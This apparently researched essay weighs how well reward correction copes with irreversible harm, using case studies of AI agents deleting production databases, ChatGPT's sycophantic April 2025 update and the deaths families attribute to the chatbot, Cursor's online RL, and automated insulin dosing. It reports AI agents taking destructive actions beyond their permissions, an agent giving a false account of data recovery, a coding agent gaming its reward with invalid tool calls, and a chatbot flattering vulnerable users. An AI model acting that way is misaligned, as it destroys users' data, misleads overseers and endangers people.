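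The false answer could have done more lasting damage than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data that still existed, or kept working until recovery became harder. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on reconstructing losses caused by AI systems, recommends that investigators of such cases rely on logs, backups and the state of the database rather than the agent's own account. The same caution applies to reward correction, since a user who relies on the agent's account may base feedback on false information.

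Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July. By 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had announced that the company had begun to automatically separate development databases from production databases, the live ones that a business depends on. Fortune (2025) lists two further changes, better rollback and a "planning-only" mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without putting live code at risk. Replit also offered Lemkin a refund.

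Replit mainly changed what the agent could reach and made its mistakes easier to undo, and none of these changes depended on teaching the agent to value data more highly. This fits the diagnosis in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* that the decisive fault was the agent's access to production data. Lemkin had stated a limit in words, but nothing in the system enforced it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

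A similar accident in 2026 came closer to a permanent loss. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles, and it kept its data with the cloud company Railway. On 24 April, a coding agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*.

The company's founder, Crane, published a detailed timeline the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a mismatch between login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token, a kind of password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web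 domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions. Railway's programming interface carried out the request without asking for confirmation, deleting the volume and the production data on it in nine seconds.

Railway stored its ordinary backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too. The latest copy Crane could find was three months old. The deletion had taken less than ten seconds, and he publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails.

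On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. PocketOS got its data back from copies that its founder had not known about and that Railway kept mainly for other kinds of disaster.

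Recovering the records took about three days, but it could not undo the disruption on Saturday. Crane had expected reconciling customer accounts with payments to take weeks. A backup limits permanent harm, but people have to manage without their data until it is restored.

Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their projects, already delayed every deletion by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds. The agent used Railway's programming interface, which had no such delay. Railway has since extended the delay to the programming interface and to backups. If it had been in place there earlier, Crane would have complained almost two days before the deletion took effect.

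The most encouraging detail of the database case for Silver and Sutton is the delay before deletion becomes final, which gives people time to complain while the damage can still be undone. But someone has to design the delay before the accident, and it only helps if the owner notices the deletion within 48 hours. No such delay was possible for most of Knight's trades, because each one gave another party a claim to the shares or the money.

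### When the backup fails as well

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test environment and destroyed a developer's database. Backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("'The database is destroyed. I am to blame': how an AI reported its mistake").

In October 2026 the Swedish edition of the television competition *The Challenge* lost its finished season a few weeks before release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites unnamed sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet, who said that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. The backup system had also failed. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI, so the agent's role is in dispute. The loss falls between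 reversible and irreversible, because the raw footage survived but the makers have to spend months editing the whole season again.

Users have reported many smaller losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on how agents handle files, lists user reports, including one of a coding agent that emptied a person's documents and desktop folders after an access error. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relays a similar allegation about Anthropic's Claude Code. Most of these accounts come from the users themselves, and they do not establish how often such deletions happen. The people affected may be less likely than a company to have a backup elsewhere.

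Where a backup is kept matters more than who or what deleted the original data. In an accident that did not involve AI, Google Cloud deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* praises the fund for keeping backups elsewhere. The fund's members still could not see their balances for a few weeks.

### Learning from the first loss

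PocketOS's database was deleted before anyone could object. People at Knight noticed the problem while the router was still trading, but each trade became final within moments, so they needed a way to stop the router at once. With any realistic correction lag, a new reward would have come too late for either company.

A defender of reward correction can reply that this standard is too high, since people and companies also learn from disasters they failed to prevent. AI agents have an advantage here because many copies can share one policy, so a lesson from one customer's deleted database can protect all the other customers if it is learned well.

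Suppose, as an illustration, that a coding agent handles a million tasks a day and deletes a customer's live database once in every 500,000, or twice a day. If correcting the agent takes 30 days, 60 customers lose a database in the meantime. Cutting the delay to two days reduces that number to four, which is a good reason to make correction faster, but independent backups would help all 60 customers, including the first.

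The reply also depends on the lesson from one mistake being broad enough to prevent different ones. Knight had such a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data to generate real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. It did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Ten months later, a different system did, and Knight lost about sixty times as much. The SEC criticised the firm for responding to the 2011 loss only with changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring."

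An AI agent might generalise better than Knight did, but a single deletion is not much to learn from. The agent could learn to avoid one command, to avoid deleting databases, or to check which environment it is in before it changes anything. Only the last of these would have prevented the PocketOS accident and also guarded against other kinds of damage. Lessons also do not pass easily from one company to another. Replit had separated its customers' databases nine months earlier, but that did not protect PocketOS, which used Cursor and Railway.

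A faulty objective may not have caused the PocketOS deletion. Written rules already prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions that nobody had requested. Afterwards, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Such explanations are weak evidence of what caused the action. But if this one is roughly right, the agent was mistaken about what its command would do, and a reward that values customers' data more highly would help only if it taught the agent to check first.

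When a correction comes after the harm, the first victim has to rely on compensation and whatever protection already exists. Replit could offer Lemkin a refund because he had his data back and had lost mostly time. Knight's owners had to give investors a claim to about 267 million new shares in return for the money that kept the firm in business.

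## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

ChatGPT is a closer test of reward correction than Knight's router or Replit's agent, because its training reward included users' ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the chatbot flatter people and agree with them too readily. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update about five days after the release began. This is probably the closest large-scale case to what Silver and Sutton propose, although their agents would learn continuously and this model stayed fixed after its release.

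### From release to withdrawal

The update changed GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI starts to release the update.
- Friday 25 April: the release is complete. Staff spend the next two days watching early usage, internal signals and user feedback.
- Sunday 27 April: staff conclude that the model is not behaving as they expected. Late that night they change the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation.
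- Monday 28 April: OpenAI begins a full return to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.
- Tuesday 29 April: the previous version is back in service, and the company publishes a short first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.
- Friday 2 May: the company publishes the longer account.

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI, the updated model paid compliments but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

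People noticed the fault quickly because it was visible in the replies. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called it "a big story" and said that several journalists had already contacted him about it.

### How the ratings changed the reward

OpenAI first fine-tunes a model on examples of good replies, then trains it by reinforcement learning. The reward for each reply combines several signals, such as whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

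OpenAI made other changes at the same time, including to memory and the freshness of the data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The two accounts do not include the signals' weights, but a hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings average 0.5 for the honest reply and 0.9 for the flattering one.

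| Weight on users' ratings | Score of the honest reply | Score of the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 35% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

When the weight rises from 20 to 35 percent, the honest reply still scores higher than the flattering one, so a developer who tests only that change may see nothing wrong. After a second increase of the same size, the flattering reply scores higher, and training then strengthens flattery.

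OpenAI wrote in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. People can rate a reply as soon as they read it, before acting on it. Silver and Sutton could fairly object that such ratings are not grounded rewards, and that people should instead report how the advice turned out. Researchers have compared these two kinds of feedback in experiments. But Silver and Sutton's own design also uses users' reported satisfaction to guide the reward network, and someone who enjoys flattery may report being satisfied for some time.

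### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI had several chances to catch the fault before the release. It ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested replies to high-stakes questions about suicide and health.

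OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users and compared the results with those of the existing version. These users seemed to like the new model. But the company judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped push the model towards flattery, so the trial couldn't easily reveal a fault that users enjoyed.

The best warning came from expert testers, who talked to the model and judged how it behaved. Some of them said that it "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI relied on the good numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

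Users in the trial saw the same model that people complained about a few days later. The trial's results may have differed from the later complaints because of how OpenAI counted reactions. An average rating can rise while a minority of users see something alarming, and people can explain a problem in a public complaint but not with a thumbs-down. The full release also reached far more people. To correct a reward, the people who run the system therefore need to collect reactions and give enough weight to the informative ones.

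### Restoring a model and correcting its training

OpenAI's quickest response was the new system prompt, which changed the model's behaviour without retraining and, according to the company, reduced much of the harm. The rollback then replaced the faulty policy with an older one, and neither step required OpenAI to find a better reward.

Correcting the training took longer. On 29 April the company said that it was testing new fixes and revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. On 2 May it still described most of its changes as plans. It planned to add tests for sycophancy, block releases over behaviour or personality problems even when trial results looked good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

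The rollback was easy partly because OpenAI had a recent version to return to. An experiential agent that had worked with someone for a year would be harder to restore. Its makers could save a copy every day, but if they discovered a fault that had begun six months earlier, going back would also erase six months of useful learning about that person.

### Advice that people had already taken

Withdrawing the update improved ChatGPT's later replies but did not help people who had already acted on earlier ones. Someone whose bad plan ChatGPT praised on Saturday might have resigned from a job or stopped eating properly by Tuesday. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes an attempt to warn individual users about the replies they had received.

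About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If the update led one in a million of them to seriously harm themselves, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would be 500 victims. A trial with 100,000 users would probably include none of them, so OpenAI could read the results carefully and still miss the harm.

Nobody seems to have documented an injury caused by ChatGPT's replies during those five days, though reporters did find replies that could have been dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which it supplied. The exchange was a test, so it shows what the model would tell a person at risk, but not that such a person was harmed.

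### Deaths that families attribute to ChatGPT

Most of the evidence of serious harm comes from lawsuits about other periods, and courts have not established the families' claims. In the best-known case, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, 13 days before OpenAI began releasing the update. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents his parents, describes their lawsuit as the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. The parents allege that over months of conversation GPT-4o made their son psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

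The Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denies responsibility for the teenager's suicide and attributes any harm at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company also claims he had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT and told the chatbot that people had ignored his appeals for help.

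On 29 April OpenAI restored the version that preceded the update, which was presumably the version in use when Adam Raine died. The rollback removed the conspicuous flattery but, if his parents are right, left a more dangerous fault that predated the update.

OpenAI did not correct that alleged fault within days either. His parents sued in August, more than three months after his death. Thubron writes that OpenAI then barred ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, but relaxed related restrictions on mental health a month later. Anyone who opened the app in late April could see the flattery and complain. But conversations about suicide are private, and the person who could best report them may be dead. In the usage data, that person may look like any other customer who stopped using the product.

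Later cases concern other versions of ChatGPT. Alice Carrier, aged 19, died in July 2025 after months of discussing suicidal thoughts with the chatbot, according to her family's claims, reported in Babel's *Матір загиблої дівчини подала до суду на OpenAI* ("The mother of a young woman who died has sued OpenAI"). CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* covers Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado who died that November. His mother alleges that the chatbot romanticised death to him.

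Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died on 22 April 2026. His parents say that 23 days earlier he had asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If their account is right, there was time to intervene before the irreversible harm occurred.

### A plan to stop epilepsy medication

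Bowen Wan's case is more directly relevant to Silver and Sutton's health assistant. Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy and took lamotrigine, a drug that prevents seizures. She worried that it affected her speech in job interviews, and in January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing it. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, her parents allege that GPT-4o wrote a schedule that took her from her full dose to zero in about 25 days. Her neurologist told The New York Times that, given her history, he would not have considered taking her off the drug.

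As the dose fell, Wan described confusion, lost time and other symptoms like those of her earlier seizures. The newspaper reviewed her chat history and found she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. ChatGPT sometimes reassured her instead of urging her to see a doctor immediately, according to the lawsuit and press reports. She took her last dose around 10 February and died about two days later. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

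OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used an older model that is no longer available. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February, more than nine months after the rollback. Nobody found her until the following day, so the removal was not a response to her death.

Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes another lawsuit, in which a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate health advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Bad health advice can do harm just by delaying treatment until it is too late to work.

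### The courts and the safeguards in late 2026

The courts are moving much more slowly than OpenAI did in April 2025. In February 2026 a California judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Tech Justice Law, an organisation on the plaintiffs' side, describes the coordinated cases in its *Case Update* as arising from GPT-4o as a product, so they are not a trial of the April update. In August another judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

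Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They accuse the company of presenting a harmful product as safe, citing, for example, dangerous medical advice and the encouragement of delusions. They also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged. Wan's parents filed their suit on 27 October. On 1 December, families were still waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*.

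OpenAI has added protections, including parental controls and, since May 2026, a feature that lets the chatbot contact another person if a user says they intend to die by suicide. Babel notes that some of these features require the user's prior consent and are available only to adults, so they may not protect a 15-year-old. OpenAI says that its newer models are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention.

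Wan's parents say that OpenAI should have limited advice on prescriptions as strictly as it limits the reproduction of copyrighted text, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behaviour, treats the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a rule that users can't override, but gives less authority to its guidance on regulated medical advice. A hard limit on prescription advice would resemble the order checks at a brokerage, because it would apply before the first harmful reply. It would also block some useful answers. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and many of them presumably have no doctor they can easily call.

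### Retraining every few hours at Cursor

Cursor, the coding tool whose models Javed mentioned, retrains on data from live use far faster than companies usually do. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step, while most other providers release new models every few months.

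Tab's reward comes from whether people accept its suggestions. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. The retrained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. This is a favourable case for learning from reactions. The user knows almost at once whether a suggestion is the edit they wanted, and rejecting a bad one costs them a moment's distraction.

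Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does larger jobs, such as editing files and running commands. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model, tests whether it has become worse, and releases it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that this full cycle took about five hours in March 2026. In one comparison, the process raised the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in users' code by 2.28 percent and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent.

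The designers still made mistakes in the reward. At first they threw away examples in which Composer called a tool, such as a file reader, with an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a penalty. The team began counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. The rate of editing fell sharply until the team noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

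Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users want their work done and each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report". Their two examples support this and are good evidence that reward correction can work. But in both cases engineers diagnosed the fault and rewrote the rule, and Jackson and colleagues don't report how long that took. A training cycle takes five hours once the reward is right, so the correction lag was longer than that.

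A five-hour cycle is also long compared with some accidents, such as the deletion at PocketOS, which took about nine seconds.

### The time before a user knows

Cursor's methods speed up relearning and release, and its monitoring helps staff notice a fault sooner, but the effects of advice take just as long to appear.

Suppose a health assistant starts recommending a harmful diet to ten new people a day. The first symptoms appear after 21 days, and staff need another three days to trace them to the assistant and change its reward.

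| Time to retrain and release | Total lag | People who have started the diet |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 54 days | 540 |
| 5 hours | about 24 days | about 242 |
| 5 minutes | 24 days | 240 |

Shortening the last step from a month to five hours spares about 300 people, which would justify a lot of engineering work, but shortening it further to five minutes spares only two more. About 210 people start the diet before the first of them feels anything, and what happens to them depends on whether the damage heals.

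Coding agents face a milder version of this delay. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer on their own, so users may respond only every few hours or less often. They point out that this feedback will also be clearer, because people will be judging a finished result. However, a bad policy will have more time to operate before the feedback arrives.

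Bowen Wan's symptoms, by contrast, appeared while she could still have gone back to her medication. A model updated every five hours could have gone through about 120 versions during the 25 days of her plan. Silver and Sutton could make a good case that her messages were the signs of concern that an experiential agent should recognise. But the benefit would depend on what the agent learned from her messages. A frightened person may give a reassuring reply a thumbs-up, and training on that rating would encourage more reassurance.

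One person's messages would also have little influence on an update based on many users. Jackson and colleagues report that their training signal is noisy and needs large batches to produce progress. Wan needed a different answer during her own conversation, and ChatGPT did not need retraining to tell her to contact her neurologist. Her parents allege that it sometimes encouraged her to keep the plan from her doctors.

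## Insulin dosing, where an action cannot be taken back

Once insulin is under the skin, it can't be removed, and it keeps lowering blood glucose (sugar) for hours. If a dosing program gives too much, the body determines how quickly harm follows, however fast the program learns. Silver and Sutton's health assistant would mostly give advice, but people with diabetes already wear devices that choose and deliver doses, so the timing of a mistake's effects is unusually well documented.

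People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to take it for life, and many people with type 2 diabetes eventually need it too. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which damages the body over years. Too much causes hypoglycaemia (a low), and a severe low can lead to unconsciousness, seizures, brain damage or death, according to the patient leaflet *High-Alert Medications*.

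### Sensor, algorithm and pump

In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm works out how much insulin to give, and a pump delivers it. Loop is an open-source example. LoopKit's *Glucose Prediction* explains that Loop forecasts glucose every five minutes from the insulin already given, the food the user has entered, the recent glucose trend and the errors in its last forecasts. Loop then adjusts the steady background flow, called basal insulin, or recommends a larger single dose, called a bolus.

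The sensor's readings are always slightly out of date, because it measures glucose in the fluid between the cells, and glucose takes time to get there from the blood. *Expanding the horizon of continuous glucose monitoring* puts the usual delay at 8 to 10 minutes, with reports of up to 45. Wei, Lunn and colleagues (2010), in *Measurement delay associated with the Guardian® RT continuous glucose monitoring system*, measured a median delay of 15.8 minutes in 12 young patients with an older sensor. When blood glucose falls quickly, it may already be low while the reading still looks normal. Software that projects the trend forward can partly compensate for this delay.

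Insulin is much slower. *High-Alert Medications* says that insulin aspart, a common rapid-acting type, starts to work after 12 to 18 minutes and lasts for three to five hours. Its US label, *NovoLog PI*, puts the peak effect one to three hours after an injection. *Faster insulin action is associated with improved glycaemic outcomes* estimated an average time to peak of 79 minutes in adults using automated delivery. Even a perfect sensor would show almost nothing about a dose in the first ten minutes, because the insulin has barely begun to act.

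How long insulin lasts also varies from person to person. *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* notes that there is no agreed standard for this duration, and that many patients and clinicians enter too short a time into their pumps. An algorithm using that setting treats earlier insulin as used up while it is still working, and may add more.

### An overdose of one and a half units

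Suppose a person's glucose is steady at 140 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and the pump gives 1.5 units too much insulin because the algorithm predicted a snack that the person never ate. Each unit lowers this person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the value that Loop's documentation uses in its examples. The excess will lower it by 75, to 65, which is below the usual threshold of 70 for low glucose.

*Modeling the activity of mealtime insulins* gives the curve that home-built systems use to estimate how strongly a dose is acting t minutes after delivery:

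activity(t) = (S / τ²) × t × (1 − t/d) × e^(−t/τ)

Here d is the total duration, τ depends on d and on the time of the peak, and S scales the curve so that the activity adds up to the whole dose. *Feature Transformation for Efficient Blood Glucose Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* gives a peak at 75 minutes for adults and a duration of six hours. With those values, τ is about 102 minutes and S is about 2.08. The table applies the curve to the excess dose, with sensor readings that lag blood glucose by ten minutes.

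| Time since the dose | Excess insulin still to act | Blood glucose (mg/dL) | Sensor reading (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 93% (1.4 units) | 135 | 137 |
| 1 hour | 78% (1.2 units) | 123 | 128 |
| 2 hours | 45% (0.7 units) | 99 | 103 |
| 3 hours | 21% (0.3 units) | 81 | 83 |
| 4 hours | 7% (0.1 units) | 70 | 72 |
| 6 hours | 0% | 65 | 65 |

An alarm set at 70 mg/dL would sound only after four hours, when the excess insulin has nearly finished acting. After one hour, the sensor already shows a fall of 12 mg/dL, and the insulin still to act will lower glucose by another 58.

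The pump can't remove that insulin, but it can withhold the basal flow. The body releases glucose all the time, and basal insulin normally balances it. For someone who receives 1 unit an hour, LoopKit calculates that an hour without basal insulin raises glucose by 50 mg/dL over the next six hours. If the pump stopped for an hour, starting one hour after the mistake, glucose would be about 104 mg/dL at the four-hour mark instead of 70. So an algorithm that detects a small error early can prevent low glucose by itself.

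Withholding basal insulin can't make up for a larger error. If the excess is 3 units, glucose falls to about 45 roughly three hours after the dose, even if the pump withholds all basal insulin from the end of the first hour. The outcome is worse if nobody reacts until an alarm sounds at 70. The sensor reads 70 a little under two hours after the dose, when blood glucose is already about 62 and 1.4 units have yet to act, which is enough to lower it by another 72. These figures are rough because they leave out the body's own defences and assume that each unit always has the same effect.

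At that point the person needs sugar. *High-Alert Medications* recommends quick treatment with juice, another sugary drink or sweets. Changing the algorithm's reward could improve the next dose, but it would not remove this one from the body, even if the agent relearned instantly. If the person is asleep or already confused, somebody else has to notice and help. Low blood sugar is reversible if treated in time, but any brain damage it causes may not be.

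### Learning from records before treating patients

Researchers who apply reinforcement learning to insulin dosing mostly avoid trial and error on patients. Oroojeni Mohammad Javad, Agboola and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforcement Learning–Based Method for Management of Type 1 Diabetes*, learned doses from clinical data. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed a neural network that computes doses for meals. Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026), in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, worked on adjusting doses continuously from sensor data. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) reports that several studies using only simulated or past data have increased the time patients spend in the target range or tailored doses to individuals.

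In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded cases without taking actions of its own. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) explains that this method is used because a partly trained policy can harm people. The project is close in spirit to Silver and Sutton's because it adapts dosing to patients' stated preferences. But its designers control how much those preferences influence the policy, so that they don't override safety.

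The results on past data look good. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* trained a policy on 5,228 patients and tested it on 920 others. It estimated an average reward of 0.0 for the policy and −1.29 for the clinicians. At an outside site the gap was smaller, −0.63 against −1.02. These figures estimate how patients would have done on doses they never received, so they are a good reason to run a trial but can't replace it.

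Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported a small first human trial of one such system in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. They used the hospital records of 12,981 patients to train a "patient model" that predicts how someone's glucose will respond to treatment. They then trained the dosing policy on this simulated patient, while keeping it close to the doses that doctors had actually given. The model's predictions of the next day's glucose were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L (about 38 mg/dL), which is more than the difference between a comfortable 100 mg/dL and low blood sugar.

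For 40 past patients, the policy's doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. The team then used the system to treat 16 hospital patients for up to five days. Their mean glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL, and nobody had severe hypoglycemia. The share of time below the target range was 1.2 percent on the first day and 1.3 percent on the last. But there was no comparison group, and the hospital supplied standard meals. A doctor also confirmed the doses twice a day, and doctors accepted 90.2 percent of the recommendations, so the good safety record reflects both the policy and the doctors' review.

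In a later, larger randomised trial, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to either the system or senior physicians for five days. Patients' glucose was in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL for 76.4 percent of the time with the system and 73.6 percent with the physicians. The difference could have been due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the system was not appreciably worse. No patient's glucose fell below 40 mg/dL in either group.

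Doctors reviewed each recommendation on their morning rounds and adopted 752 of 760, or 98.9 percent. The rate may be this high because the doses were good, or because busy doctors had come to trust the machine. The trial's results don't show which, and the difference would matter if a later version recommended worse doses.

Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, found seven randomised trials of various kinds of AI-assisted dosing. None reported an increase in severe low blood sugar, though the trials were generally small and short. In one, a neural network controlled six adults' insulin pumps at home for a week. It copied an existing algorithm so closely that 99 percent of its small doses differed from the algorithm's by less than 0.032 units. These results are encouraging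 for automated dosing, but they provide little evidence about an agent that keeps changing its own policy while it treats someone.

### Penalties for lows, and limits outside the policy

Wang and colleagues' reward scores each glucose reading between −1 and 1. Any reading below 70 mg/dL scores −1. Above 70, the score follows a risk formula, which in its standard form gives about 1 near 112, 0 at 180, and −1 from about 220 upwards.

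A drop from 70 to 69 therefore lowers the score by a full point, which strongly discourages lows. But a reading of 68 scores the same as one of 35, though the first calls for a glass of juice and the second may call for an ambulance. By this score alone, one reading of 35 is better than two of 68. Designers could correct this by penalizing deep lows more heavily. The problem is visible in the formula, so they shouldn't have to wait for a patient's distress to discover it.

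Wang and colleagues did not rely on the reward alone. Training kept the policy near the doctors' doses, the system could recommend only 1 to 40 units at a time, and a doctor could reject any dose. Automated pumps need limits that work without a doctor present. AndroidAPS, another open-source system, caps each small automatic dose at the lowest of three amounts, according to AndroidAPS's *OpenAPS features*:

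- the basal insulin for a set period, such as 30 minutes
- half the insulin that the algorithm thinks the person currently needs
- whatever remains under a cap on the total insulin active in the body

For a person with a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, an apparent need of 1.5 units, and a cap of 3 units with 2.8 already active, the three amounts are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.2 units, so the pump gives at most 0.2. The cap on total active insulin is especially important because a limit on single doses still allows many small doses in a row. The first few will have barely changed the sensor reading by the time the algorithm decides on the next.

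Loop also has a glucose floor, which LoopKit's *Algorithm Overview* calls the Glucose Safety Limit. The algorithm adjusts doses to bring glucose into range while aiming to keep it above that limit. Researchers are adding similar protection to learned policies. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* combines a dosing policy with a forecaster that estimates its own uncertainty and checks whether a proposed dose is safe.

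These limits can block a bad dose even when the reward that produced it is wrong, but they can also block insulin a person needs. Someone who eats a large meal may need more than the cap allows and will then have high blood glucose for a few hours. A forecast-based limit gives weaker protection if the algorithm uses the wrong duration for the person's insulin, because the forecast will be wrong too. A fixed cap in units avoids this problem but doesn't adjust to the person's glucose.

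### Devices that change after approval

A regulator approves a medical device using evidence about the version in front of it. If the device keeps learning, that evidence gradually stops describing the device patients are using. Some commercial systems adapt, but with far less freedom than an experiential agent would have. Omnipod 5 recalculates the user's total daily insulin each time the user replaces the Pod, its disposable pump. Omnipod explains that this lets the system follow slow changes such as growth, ageing and weight gain. The system then sets the background, or basal, rate by assuming that basal insulin makes up about half of the total.

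For larger changes, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan*. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes without a new application for each. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr, this applies only to changes the plan covers.

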